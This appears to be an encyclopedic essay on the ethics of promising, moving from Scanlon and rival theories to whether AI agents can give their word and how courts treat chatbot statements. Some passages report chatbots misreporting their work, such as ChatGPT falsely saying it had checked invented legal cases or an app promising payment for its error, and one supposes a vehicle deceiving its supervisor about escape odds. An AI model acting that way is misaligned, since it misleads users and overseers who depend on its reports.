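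Kolodny and Wallace solve the problem by appealing to the social practice of promising. They argue that promisors can raise expectations because people tend to keep promises and expect others to do the same. Anyone who benefits from a just and useful practice has a duty to do her part in it. So even before the caller expects anything, the receptionist has a duty to hold the room, and this gives the caller a reason to expect that she will. Once the caller expects it, Principle F also applies, and the receptionist owes it to the caller in particular to hold the room.

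Van Roojen thinks Scanlon can answer the objection without appealing to a practice. He and a companion once got separated while driving two vehicles to Nebraska, before mobile phones were cheap. Each rang van Roojen's parents and passed on messages through them. Ringing made sense for each only if the other would ring too, and each could expect the other to ring because it made sense. Thomas Schelling had found people reasoning this way when he asked them to meet someone in New York without agreeing on a place. Most chose Grand Central Station.

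This kind of reasoning can start from a weak reason. When the receptionist says she intends to hold the room, the caller has some reason to expect that she will, because people are supposed to be truthful about their intentions. If Principle F also covers partial confidence, the receptionist then has a further reason to hold the room, which gives the caller more reason to expect it. According to van Roojen, people who can see where this reasoning leads can go straight to the conclusion.

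This seems to answer the charge of circularity, but the caller still needs a reason to think the receptionist is being truthful about her intentions, just as the caller needed one when she asked about the rate. Kolodny and Wallace's solution also depends on the fact that most people keep their promises. Under either solution, a promise can't give someone who knows nothing about how promisors behave well-founded confidence.

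Van Roojen also argues that theories based on a practice have a circularity problem of their own. If people must keep promises only because a practice of promising exists, then the first people to make promises had no obligation to keep them. They must have kept them because they mistakenly believed they were obligated to, until enough people did this to create a practice. Van Roojen admits that this story is coherent, but it requires an error that Scanlon's account does not. The objection matters less for the caller, who lives in a society where the practice already exists.

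### Conventions, powers and invitations

Hume and John Rawls both use a convention to explain why people are obliged to keep their promises. Hume thought promises would be unintelligible without one. In his account, people see that everyone gains if they all keep their agreements, so they start keeping them out of self-interest, and moral feeling later adds to this motive.

Rawls compared the rules of promising to the rules of baseball. Without those rules, nobody could hit a home run, however far they hit a ball. Similarly, saying "I promise" counts as promising only because of a rule that anyone who says it in the right circumstances must do what they said, unless they have an excuse. Rawls added a principle of fairness to explain why this rule creates a moral obligation. People must do their part in an institution if it is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. If the receptionist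 wins the caller's custom with a promise and then breaks it, she is free-riding on everyone who keeps theirs.

The usual objection is that Rawls's explanation misidentifies whom the receptionist has wronged. She owes the caller an apology, and it is the caller's forgiveness that matters. Other people can criticise her, but if her only fault were failing to support a practice, everyone who supports it would have as much reason to complain as the caller. Kolodny and Wallace avoid this objection by combining the practice with Principle F, which gives the caller a complaint of her own.

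Other philosophers think that promising is a normative power, an ability to change people's rights and duties by declaring an intention to change them. On this view, the obligation to keep a promise requires neither a convention nor the promisee's confidence. *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism* (Shiffrin 2007) compares this power to consent. A patient who consents to an examination makes it permissible for the doctor to touch her, which would otherwise be assault. Few people find it mysterious that she can do this just by expressing her will.

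Supporters of this view give different reasons why people have the power to promise. Joseph Raz bases the power on its value, since people who can commit themselves to others can cooperate and form relationships of dependence and trust. Owens (2006), in *A Simple Theory of Promising*, thinks that people often want authority over what someone else does for its own sake. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me. He rejects the common assumption that people want promises for information about what others will do.

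Shiffrin argues that people couldn't have decent relationships as equals without the power to promise. Suppose A badly wants to move to another city, but only if her friend B comes too. B is inclined to go but has other attractive options. If B can only tell her what he currently intends, he remains free to change his mind. A might put off preparing for the move, try to win him over with favours, or keep arguing for the city long after he is tired of hearing about it. B can end this by promising to go, even if he is still unconvinced that the city is the better choice. His promise transfers to A his right to decide whether he goes.

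The normative-power view avoids the circle because the caller's confidence plays no part in creating the obligation. She can be confident if she thinks the receptionist has given her a right and is the sort of person who respects it. However, Shiffrin acknowledges that she argues people must have the power to promise without directly showing how it is possible. A convention theorist will answer that a practice makes it possible.

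Southwood and Friedrich, in *Promises beyond assurance*, stay closer to Scanlon but offer two kinds of counterexample to his account and replace assurance with trust. Elsewhere they explain that a promisor invites the promisee to trust her to do something. If the promisee accepts the invitation, or at least does not reject it, the promisor is obliged not to betray the trust she invited. Trusting her in this sense involves some faith in her character. Hinchman, who treats telling as an invitation to trust, takes a similar view of promising.

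This fits promises between friends better than it fits the receptionist's promise. The caller may have no opinion of the receptionist's character and may expect the room to be held only because hotels usually hold rooms when they say they will. If the receptionist forgets, she has let the caller down, but calling that a betrayal would be an exaggeration. The same is true of the author who misses a deadline.

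### A promise that nobody believes

Scanlon discusses a case that is awkward for his account, the Profligate Pal. Pal asks for a loan and sincerely promises to repay it. He has broken so many promises that the lender doesn't believe him, but lends him the money anyway. Pal has not led the lender to expect repayment, so Principle F doesn't apply. Yet it seems obvious that he ought to pay the money back.

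Scanlon agrees that Pal ought to repay the loan, but suggests that the reason is gratitude or something similar. Shiffrin objects that people don't normally show gratitude for a gift by returning it. The lender might also tell Pal that the money isn't charity and that he wants it back because they made a deal. Shiffrin then changes the case of the guilty secret so that gratitude can't explain the obligation. Harold is now so anxious that he tells his friend Hedda he thinks she will almost certainly gossip. Hedda has sincerely promised not to, and she must keep her promise even though Harold expects her to break it.

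Shiffrin also points out that Scanlon's view would make it hard for people like Pal to reform. If a bad record prevented Pal from making binding promises, he could not make and keep one to show that he had become reliable.

One might try to save Principle F by supposing that the lender is slightly more confident of repayment after Pal promises. Van Roojen's version of the principle covers partial confidence, but he suggests that the strength of a promisor's reason to keep a promise may depend on how much reason he has given the other person to expect him to keep it. In that case, the more promises Pal had already broken, the less reason he would have to keep this one, which seems backwards.

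Rawls can say that Pal has an obligation because he used a just practice to get the loan. Kolodny and Wallace can say this too, but they rely on the promisee's expectation to explain why a broken promise wrongs him in particular. Since the lender expects nothing, it is unclear why he would have more right to complain than anyone else who takes part in the practice. Friedrich and Southwood can point out that the lender did not reject Pal's invitation to trust him. But if the lender never trusted Pal, it is hard to see what trust Pal would betray by keeping the money.

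The normative-power view gives the simplest answer. Pal gave the lender a right to repayment, and the lender has that right whether or not he expects Pal to respect it. He must take Pal's promise as sincere, not as a joke, but Shiffrin argues that this is different from believing Pal will pay.

Liberman (2020) notes that arguing from unusual cases like this one assumes that a theory of promising should cover every plausible promissory obligation. Someone who rejected that assumption could keep Principle F for promises that people believe. Even so, the case is good evidence that a promise can create an obligation without inspiring confidence. The lender has a claim against Pal, but he would be foolish to spend the money before he gets it back.

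### Why the promisee can release the promisor

If the caller decides to stay with a friend, she can tell the receptionist to let the room go, which releases the receptionist from her promise to hold it. The receptionist can't release herself by announcing that she has changed her mind, and people who merely rely on the promise can't release her either. In Hawley's example of the party, the parents rely on the friend's promise, but only the daughter, to whom the friend made it, can release the friend from it.

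Scanlon's Principle F lets the person who received an assurance release the person who gave it. The receptionist leads the caller to expect that she will hold the room unless the caller agrees otherwise, and her obligation has the same exception. This makes sense if the obligation protects the caller's interest in being assured, because the caller can decide that she no longer needs that protection.

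On the normative-power view, a promisee can release the promisor because of what the promisor has given them. H. L. A. Hart wrote that the promisee gains temporary authority over the promisor's will on a specific matter. The receptionist has given the caller the right to decide whether she holds the room, so the caller can insist on it or release her. Convention theorists can include release among the rules of promising. But if the receptionist's obligation is to everyone who takes part in the practice, these theorists need to explain why the caller can cancel it without the others' agreement.

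Hobbes argued that nobody can bind himself by a promise to himself, because he could release himself whenever he liked. Some philosophers now defend promises to oneself, but his argument shows why it matters that people can't cancel the promises they make to others. If a hotel receptionist tells a caller "I'll hold your room unless I decide not to", the caller learns something about the receptionist's present intention but gains no right to the room.

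Promisees can also refuse a promise. Stephen Darwall compares promises to gifts, which nobody can force on another person. Shiffrin doesn't think the promisee has to accept a promise for it to bind, but she agrees that the promisee must be able to reject it easily.

### Promising when you might fail

Someone may be obligated to keep a promise that he should never have made. Liberman (2019), in *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, separates whether a promise is binding from whether it is permissible to make. She gives four conditions for making one. The person promising must promise something morally permissible, avoid deceiving the person she promises, be firmly committed to doing what she promises, and be realistic about what she can do. Someone who promises to come to your party but would drop it for a better one isn't firmly committed. A teacher who promises to grade a hundred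 students' papers in a day isn't being realistic.

A promisor can meet these conditions without being certain of success. Liberman imagines a farmer called MacDonald who promises to give his farm to his daughter, although the government may seize the land to build a highway. He can be fully committed to giving it to her, and he doesn't deceive her as long as she knows about the risk. If the government takes the farm, he has a good excuse for breaking his promise.

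Now suppose MacDonald's doubts are about himself. His friends think farming is men's work, and he knows he may give in to their jeers and leave the farm to his son. Liberman argues that MacDonald shouldn't make the promise. If he expects to give in, he probably isn't committed enough, and if he is fully committed anyway, he is being unrealistic. His friends' jeers would not excuse him, because he could have ignored them.

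Slight doubts about one's own reliability don't rule out making a promise. How much doubt is acceptable depends on how much the promise matters to the person receiving it, including how much they rely on it and what they have already spent. A receptionist who sometimes forgets late arrivals might reasonably promise to leave a newspaper outside a caller's door, but shouldn't promise to hold the last room in town.

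This may seem too strict, since people often promise to quit smoking or stay faithful when they know that many others have failed. *The Promising Puzzle* accepts that it is wrong to promise against the evidence, but argues that people's evidence often supports believing they will succeed where they or others have failed before, and that they may then promise. Pal could therefore permissibly promise if something about him had changed since his last loan, but he would need more than a sincere wish to do better.

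Someone with doubts about keeping a promise might promise only to try. That is sensible for a surgeon who can't guarantee that an operation will succeed. But Berislav Marušić, whose argument Liberman uses, objects to promising a partner that you will try to be faithful. Being faithful is up to you, and promising to try makes your own choice look like something outside your control.

A promisor might also add a condition. I might promise to take you on a picnic if it is sunny. If the day turns out cloudy, I have no obligation to take you and don't owe you an apology. Such conditions are useful when they name a specific risk. If a receptionist says "I'll hold your room unless the manager needs it for someone else", the caller knows what could go wrong and can decide whether to book elsewhere. A receptionist who says only "I'll hold it if I can" can decide later what counted as being able to.

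Liberman mainly advises people who doubt their own resolve to make failure less likely before they promise. When Carmen Trutanich ran for City Attorney of Los Angeles, he promised not to seek higher office during his term, and pledged to take out a newspaper ad calling himself a liar if he did. He later ran for district attorney and never placed the ad. Liberman suggests that Trutanich could have paid the newspaper in advance and authorised it to print the ad if he ran. Pal could likewise arrange for his bank to pay the lender on his next payday. The lender would then have a reason to expect the money even if he still thought Pal was unreliable.

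## Whether an AI agent can give its word, and who answers for it

When a booking agent tells its user "I'll cancel it if the meeting moves," it is unclear whether the agent has made a promise and whom the user should complain to if it doesn't cancel. When a receptionist says she will hold a room, nobody doubts that she has made a promise and is the person to complain to, even if she is lying or later forgets. Some philosophers deny that the agent has promised anything. Others think there is a promise, but that the company behind the agent made it. Meanwhile, courts have had to decide what companies owe to people who believed their chatbots.

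### What a machine might lack

Many theories of language hold that words mean something because a speaker uses them to convey intentions, beliefs or commitments. Chatbots have none of these in the usual sense, so on such theories their output is literally meaningless, as Mallory explains in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023). Bernard Williams argued more narrowly that people can assert something sincerely only if they could also choose to assert what they don't believe, and that a machine has no such choice.

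Elizabeth Fricker, who writes on testimony, calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony". But she accepts that passengers who discover that the voice is automated still have their reason for believing it, as Freiman notes in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024).

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that present language models can assert anything, but thinks their lack of intentions is not enough to show this. An opponent can call what the machine does "quasi-assertion" instead, and maintain that hearers learn from it in the same way as from an assertion. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller had asked why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it, but not when a computer makes the same one over the same loudspeaker. If passengers learn their gate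 equally well from both, the employee's intention seems to make no difference to them.

Whether an agent has intentions may matter more when it makes a promise. If an agent promises to cancel a room without intending to, the missing intention doesn't settle whether the promise binds, because a lying promise still binds. But a person who makes a lying promise at least intends the other person to think he is binding himself, and it is doubtful that the agent intends even that.

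Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that taking people at their word presupposes that they know what they are talking about and are sincere. Both require beliefs, which he thinks chatbots don't have. One of his examples is a 2023 case in which a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and took its word when it replied that it had double-checked and that they were in legal databases. It had not consulted any database and had no means of doing so.

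Part of the trouble was that ChatGPT had no way to check. Magnus describes chatbots as having only words to go on, but that description fits less well when an agent can search the databases. Being able to search doesn't settle whether the agent has beliefs. The user can't tell from the words "I double-checked" whether the system is able to check.

Other writers think the obstacle is responsibility. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes several of them before disagreeing. Philip Nickel wrote in 2013 that it is absurd to hold a computer system accountable for a promise or assertion. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn suggest that a speaker can assert something only if hearers keep track of her credibility, she is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for her. Users can rate a chatbot's answers poorly and feed the ratings back to it, but Butlin and Viebahn hold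 that nothing is good or bad for a system without interests of its own. Maitra and Nolan's theory, on which speakers stake their reputations, leads to a similar result, because the booking agent has nothing to stake, though the travel site that runs it may have a good deal.

Almotahari's own reason for denying that language models can assert is that they can't have "discursive respect" for the people they talk to. A speaker has discursive respect for someone if she is disposed to take that person's goal in the conversation properly into account when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. When people pass on knowledge by giving their word, the speaker normally wants to get things right for the hearer. Almotahari holds that anything incapable of such respect can't assert in this sense.

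Almotahari argues from what people owe a chatbot rather than by looking for discursive respect inside the model. A cooperative conversation is a joint undertaking, so fairness requires each party to return any discursive respect the other has for them. If you ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether they need help and walk off as they start to explain, you have treated them badly. But you owe a chatbot nothing when you close the browser tab while it is still answering. People would owe it respect if it had any for them, and since they don't, Almotahari concludes that it has none.

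The last step is doubtful. Almotahari suggests that nobody owes a chatbot this respect because a slight can't hurt it. If so, the absence of a duty might show only that the chatbot can't be hurt, and it might still be disposed to get things right for the user. His conclusion is also less damaging to the user than it sounds, because he allows that a model might pass on knowledge as a reliable clock or a monkey's calls do. The user could then learn from the agent that her room is booked, even though the agent would not have given her its word.

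### Words without a committed speaker

Mallory accepts that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, and uses make-believe to explain how people can still talk to chatbots and learn from them. In a game where the floor is lava, a real carpet serves as a prop, and facts about the carpet determine what the players should imagine. Make-believe can also teach people about the world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is. Likewise, a chatbot's user imagines that somebody is telling her something, and may learn something true.

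Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the therapist program ELIZA, worried about his secretary's state of mind when she asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Mallory thinks she need not have been deluded, because she could have been imagining a therapist without believing she was talking to one.

The make-believe account works better for a report like "The room is booked" than for a promise like "I'll cancel it." A make-believe report can carry real information, because the user only needs the words to match the booking. But a character in a game can make promises only within the game, and the user wants a real cancellation and somebody real to complain to. Magnus points out that even for reports, the account doesn't settle whether the user should believe what she reads.

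In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens separates promises from the speaker's intentions. People used to assume that an email promising something was a promise. Now that a language model may have written it, anyone who thinks promises require a speaker's intention can no longer be confident of that. Cousens suggests that an utterance gets its force from its contribution to the "conversational score", the running record of who has said what and what the parties may now take for granted. "I'll cancel it" could change that record whoever or whatever produced it. This view implies that people might sometimes promise without intending to. It also leaves a question for the user, who may now be entitled to expect a cancellation but still needs to know who owes it to her.

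Freiman argues that the problem lies in theories of testimony, which commonly assume that a testifier has intentions, that others can judge it as a rational and responsible agent, and that it is the kind of thing people can trust. Each assumption limits testimony to humans. Yet a driver who hears from her navigation system that road 31 is closed comes to believe it. Freiman proposes the term "AI-testimony" for output that meets three conditions. It must state that something is so, a machine must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved, and the hearer must perceive it as closely resembling human speech.

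These conditions classify the agent's report but don help the user decide whether to believe it, because none of them concerns accuracy and a bad system can sound as human as a good one. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, argues that such new concepts do little to answer practical questions such as which AI systems to rely on. It recommends reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, while remembering that this is only a model. That is sensible advice for a user who wants to know whether her room is booked. It is riskier when she relies on the agent's promise, because a human who says "I'll cancel it" will normally still be around next week to do so, and the agent may not be.

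### Speaking for the company

A popular answer is that an AI system speaks for the people who designed it or own it. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel call a system's utterances "proxy speech acts", performed on behalf of the engineers who designed it. Others say the system speaks for its owners. In that case, the booking agent is like a spokesperson, and the user has the travel site's word that it will cancel the room.

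Löhr agrees that something like the proxy account holds for simple transactions. If you order chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But he thinks the account fails for more sophisticated systems that keep learning from their users. He imagines a future Alexa sold with a warning that it will need perhaps a year to get to know its buyer. This Alexa promises to buy you a new product on its release, and then doesn't. Amazon can check that the program works, but it can't explain why Alexa failed, and it had no control over what Alexa said. Löhr concludes that you can't reasonably hold Amazon to the promise, and holding Alexa to it seems no better.

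He calls this a speech-act responsibility gap. The idea of a responsibility gap comes from Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 imagined a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this, so it is hard to find anyone to blame. Critics reply that such cases may just be accidents.

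Löhr thinks this reply fails for speech, because a promise creates an obligation to a particular person. The agent's words seem to entitle the user to have the room cancelled, but perhaps no one has taken on the matching obligation. Löhr would prefer that people broaden the notion of responsibility to cover certain chatbots. The other option he sees is to accept that chatbots don't really speak, which would leave us with no language to describe what they do.

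The second option is more plausible than Löhr suggests. As Almotahari observes, people naturally say "the printer says the ink is low." They understand each other, and nobody holds the printer responsible.

His case for excusing Amazon also has a weakness, since hotels answer for receptionists whose exact words they can neither predict nor control. If the warning in the manual excuses Amazon, it does so by telling the buyer not to count on what Alexa says, so she has less of a claim in the first place. The gap is more worrying when a company encourages people to rely on a system and then disowns what the system tells them.

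Proxy accounts, which treat an agent's assurance as a promise from whomever the agent speaks for, have a different problem when the user runs the agent herself. If the agent speaks for its owner when it says "I'll cancel it" about her hotel booking, she is only making a promise to herself, which Hobbes thought could not bind her. If it speaks for the engineers who designed it, the promise comes from people who don't know the booking exists.

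### Could the system hold a commitment itself?

Extending responsibility to chatbots requires a way to tell which ones qualify. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a test that does not depend on finding beliefs or intentions inside the system. He starts from the idea that a commitment is more than a habit of doing the right thing. Someone with a commitment may fail to live up to it, but she keeps trying when it becomes harder and does better when she can.

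Fleig-Goldstein claims that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards that goal. To test for this capacity, an experimenter chooses a goal and an environment, and identifies the system's constraints, which are facts about it that hold back its performance, such as a limited memory or misleading text in its prompt. A system is "resource-rational" if it does as well as its constraints permit. The experimenter then changes the constraints, and the system has the capacity if it adapts so that it is resource-rational again.

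A system's commitment is absolute if the system adapts to a change in any constraint, and bounded if it adapts only to some changes. One system is more committed than another if every constraint that defeats its commitment also defeats the other's, and at least one other constraint defeats only the other's. Many commitments can't be ranked this way. For example, one vegan might eat meat only when a restaurant has nothing else, and another only to avoid social awkwardness.

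An experimenter could test whether the booking agent is committed to what it says by cutting off its access to the calendar. An agent that only had a habit of saying "I'll cancel it" would keep saying it. A committed agent might watch the user's email for news of the meeting, or tell her that she will now have to pass on any news herself.

Fleig-Goldstein thinks that current language models already have genuine but bounded commitments. His evidence includes two older OpenAI models. When users told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 is 7, it would often apologise and agree, whereas GPT-4 stuck to 6. He takes this as a sign that GPT-4 was committed to rational norms. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show either of them changing its approach under pressure. GPT-4 may simply have had a firmer disposition to get sums right.

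His example of failure is more persuasive. When users asked for a room with no elephant, many image generators drew one with an elephant. When users complained, the systems often apologised and produced a "corrected" picture that still had an elephant. He takes a repeated inability to correct such errors as evidence that a system lacks the kind of commitment responsibility requires. He thinks people may excuse failures that an agent can't reasonably overcome and forgive ones that it can, but that an agent that can't improve enough is not competent to be held responsible.

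Passing the test would not by itself create an obligation to anyone. Fleig-Goldstein says that a system could be committed to winning at chess, and nobody would have a right to its victory or the power to release it from that commitment. A system that met his conditions would have the persistence that a promisee hopes for, but the user's claim to the cancellation would need another source, such as the law or a theory of promising that applied to machines.

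### What courts have decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns what an airline's chatbot told a customer about bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that Air Canada offered reduced bereavement fares and that people who had already travelled could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that said customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought tickets to Toronto and back, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The following February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

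The tribunal treated this as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada replied that the correct information was elsewhere on its site. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

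Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to suggest, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

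To calculate the damages, the tribunal used the fare of about $380 each way that an employee had quoted by phone, and added taxes and charges. It awarded Moffatt $650.88, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, or C$812.02 in total. (The two ticket prices add up to ten dollars more than the figure the tribunal used, so the award was probably slightly too low.)

The tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as the airline's own representation, which is close to what the proxy accounts recommend, but it did not rely on any theory of chatbot speech. Air Canada lost because it had been careless and Moffatt's reliance on the answer was reasonable. The decision is therefore narrower than PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), which concludes that companies are liable for what their AI systems say on their behalf.

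On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich also attributed an AI system's words to the company that ran it. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. The court called these claims "the defendant's own statements", as Heaton reports in *You can't blame the AI* (2026). Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. According to Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026), the court rejected this argument because the summary was a self-contained statement with no hint that it might be unreliable. The publishers were complaining about what Google told other people, and had not relied on the summaries themselves.

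An incident at a BMW dealership in Toronto, which CBC News reported in 2026, comes closer to a promise. Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell back his BMW X3, and the dealership's chatbot, Quinn, offered him C$27,162.79 by text. When he asked for $28,000, Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested that he come in at 3:30 to settle it, according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. A sales consultant then called to withdraw the offer and explained that Quinn was a chatbot. Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000* reports that Quinn had never said so and that the dealership put the car's value closer to $20,000. The dealership said the chatbot had confused the amount Giacomelli still owed on the car with the price the dealership would pay, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026).

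The dealership reinstated the original offer after CBC contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted. No court ruled on whether Quinn's offer was binding, and the dealership may have acted only to avoid bad publicity.

A Chinese court has ruled that an AI app's promise to a user did not bind the app's provider. In June 2025 the user asked the app about university admissions. The app gave a wrong campus address, insisted it was correct, promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued, and Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* reports that the court dismissed the claim in January 2026. It held that AI is not a legal subject and cannot act as an agent or representative, so the promise did not express the provider's intent. Providers must warn users clearly about errors and take reasonable measures to avoid them, but they do not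 guarantee that every answer is correct.

These outcomes fit the difference between reports and promises. A false statement can cost the hearer money no matter who meant it, so a court can ask whether the company that presented it took enough care. A promise requires someone to make a commitment, and the Hangzhou court found that the provider had not made one. The comparison is loose, because the cases come from different legal systems and users have more reason to rely on an airline's chatbot answering a question about fares than on a general-purpose app offering to pay for its mistakes. Still, the responsibility gap looks narrower in law for a report such as "It is refundable" than for a promise such as "I'll cancel it."

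A promise can also mislead someone even if it binds nobody. Another article on Mondaq argues that a customer may have reasonably relied on a chatbot's statement that the company would waive a fee, even if the chatbot had no authority to waive it. Much depends on the setting the company has created. A customer has more reason to rely on a chatbot inside her account that addresses her by name and gives her a payment deadline than on one that looks up office hours on a public page. A general warning about errors may count for less inside the account.

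### When the agent works for the user

The chatbots at Air Canada and BMW Toronto spoke to customers on behalf of the companies, but the booking agent is supposed to act for the user. If the user had hired a human travel agent instead, the law would hold that person to a higher standard than it held Air Canada.

The American Law Institute's third Restatement of Agency (2006), an influential summary of American common law, requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the agency. The agent must also pass on relevant facts that he knows the principal would want. A travel agent acting for a caller can't secretly steer her to a more expensive hotel because it pays him a commission, and if he knows that refunds stop 48 hours before arrival, he should tell her. A hotel receptionist, who acts for the hotel, need not tell the caller that the hotel next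 door is cheaper.

These duties are hard to apply to software. The Restatement requires both principal and agent to consent to an agency relationship, and its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The duties more plausibly fall on the deployer. A travel site might owe the user loyalty and disclosure if it has agreed to act for her, but its terms may say that it only supplies a tool.

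The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue, in an essay that Heaton summarises, that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. This would give an airline's customers someone to hold responsible, but it would be less helpful to the user of a travel site's booking agent, because the site would be the principal and an agent owes its loyalty to its principal. If the user deploys the agent herself, she becomes the principal, but she may have to answer to the hotel for what the agent does. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. A user whose agent books a non-refundable room by mistake may therefore have to pay for it.

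An agent can also do what it reports and still leave its user unprotected. Suppose it types "I dispute this transaction" into the chatbot of the user's bank and tells the user, "I've disputed the charge." Mondaq warns that a company's chatbot may answer such a message politely without sending it to the people who handle disputes. Whether the message counts as legal notice depends on the governing rules, the channel and the bank's procedures.

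Some developers publish rules for how their models should treat users even when a deployer would prefer otherwise. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets deployers restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against them. Whatever the deployer instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and point them to emergency services when someone's life is at risk. It should not deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human, manipulate them against their interests, or help anyone act illegally against them.

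OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above the deployer's instructions, and the deployer's instructions above the user's. The February 2025 version prohibited the model from steering users to pursue its own agenda, for instance by concealing relevant facts, and deployers could not change that rule. The rule against misleading users was only a default, which deployers could override with explicit instructions.

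Rules like these affect whether a booking agent will lie about the refund terms when the travel site would profit from the lie. They don't give the agent access to the calendar or entitle the user to a refund if the meeting is rescheduled but the booking isn't changed.

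## Assurance as anything that raises or lowers trust

Engineers who build autonomous systems want people to rely on a system when it is likely to work and to step in when it isn't. One group of these engineers uses "assurance" for anything about a system that affects how much its user trusts it, even if nobody has promised anything.

Israelsen and Ahmed think Sheridan and Hennessy were perhaps the first to use the word "assurance" for something that passes between an autonomous machine and its user. Researchers on online shopping studied much the same thing under other names, such as "trust cues", the features of a website that influence how far customers trust the seller. In 2015 Lillard and colleagues formally defined assurances for autonomous systems. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, widened the definition to any property or behaviour of an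 artificial agent that can raise or lower a user's trust. His 2019 survey with Ahmed keeps this definition.

### The trust cycle

Israelsen and Ahmed explain their terms with a military example. A driverless vehicle leads a small convoy carrying a VIP through a network of roads where a hostile pursuer is looking for it. Roadside sensors cover only parts of the network and sometimes give false alarms. The vehicle can take a long route that helps it locate the pursuer, or head straight for the exit and risk running into him. A human supervisor watches remotely. She doesn't know in detail how the vehicle works, but she can question its actions, make it more cautious or more aggressive, and tell it what she knows about the pursuer.

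The supervisor's trust is her willingness to rely on the vehicle's planning when the VIP's safety is at stake. Her trust affects what she does, such as approving or rejecting a route. Israelsen and Ahmed call these actions trust-related behaviours. They affect what the vehicle does next. What the vehicle does, and what it reports about its chances of escape, then affects her trust, and the cycle repeats. The user who closed her laptop after reading "I'll cancel it" had gone through this cycle once.

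In this model an assurance affects behaviour only through trust. Israelsen stresses that no assurance can force a user to act, because he wants the human to work with the machine rather than be a puppet. Trust also depends on things that the agent can't easily change, such as how willing the user is to depend on machines in general and whether she thinks regulations are adequate. The 2019 survey therefore concentrates on three things that an agent can affect more directly: whether the user thinks the agent is competent, whether she can predict what it will do, and whether she thinks the situation is normal.

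People can rely on an agent too much, which Israelsen and Ahmed call misuse, or too little, which they call disuse. Both terms come from Parasuraman and Riley's earlier work on automation. A supervisor who stops watching because the vehicle has always got through before may be misusing it. Taking over at the first odd turn may be disuse. Disuse is probably harder to correct, because a supervisor who never lets the vehicle drive never sees it drive well.

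Many researchers want assurances to "calibrate" trust, which means bringing it into line with how reliable the system is. Israelsen and Ahmed would calibrate users' behaviour instead, because trust has several dimensions, nobody can measure it directly, and people rate it inconsistently. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise the trust users reported, but users' behaviour did not reflect those reports. A designer who relied on a questionnaire would have misjudged the feedback's effect.

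Behaviour is not a perfect guide to trust either, since a supervisor may take the controls because she is bored. Making behaviour the target could also encourage deception. Suppose a supervisor habitually relies on the vehicle too much. If the vehicle calculates a 70% chance of escape but reports 40%, she might watch it exactly as closely as she should, but only because it deceived her. A designer therefore needs a separate requirement that assurances be true, which the definition doesn't include. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues do include one in a later paper, *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), where they want agents to examine and communicate their limits "truthfully and objectively".

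### From integral to supplemental

The 2019 survey covers only soft assurances. Hard ones help engineers certify the vehicle, but few supervisors could use them during a mission. However, designers can sometimes turn a hard assurance into a soft one. Raman and colleagues developed a method that lets non-experts give a robot its task in structured everyday language. The software builds a controller guaranteed to follow the instructions if they are consistent, and otherwise the robot explains which ones it can't satisfy.

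Israelsen and Ahmed arrange soft assurances by how much the agent's own performance depends on them. An agent works much worse without an integral assurance, while a designer could remove a supplemental one without affecting the agent's performance at all. They find seven classes, and give an example of each from the convoy. From the most integral to the most supplemental, they are:

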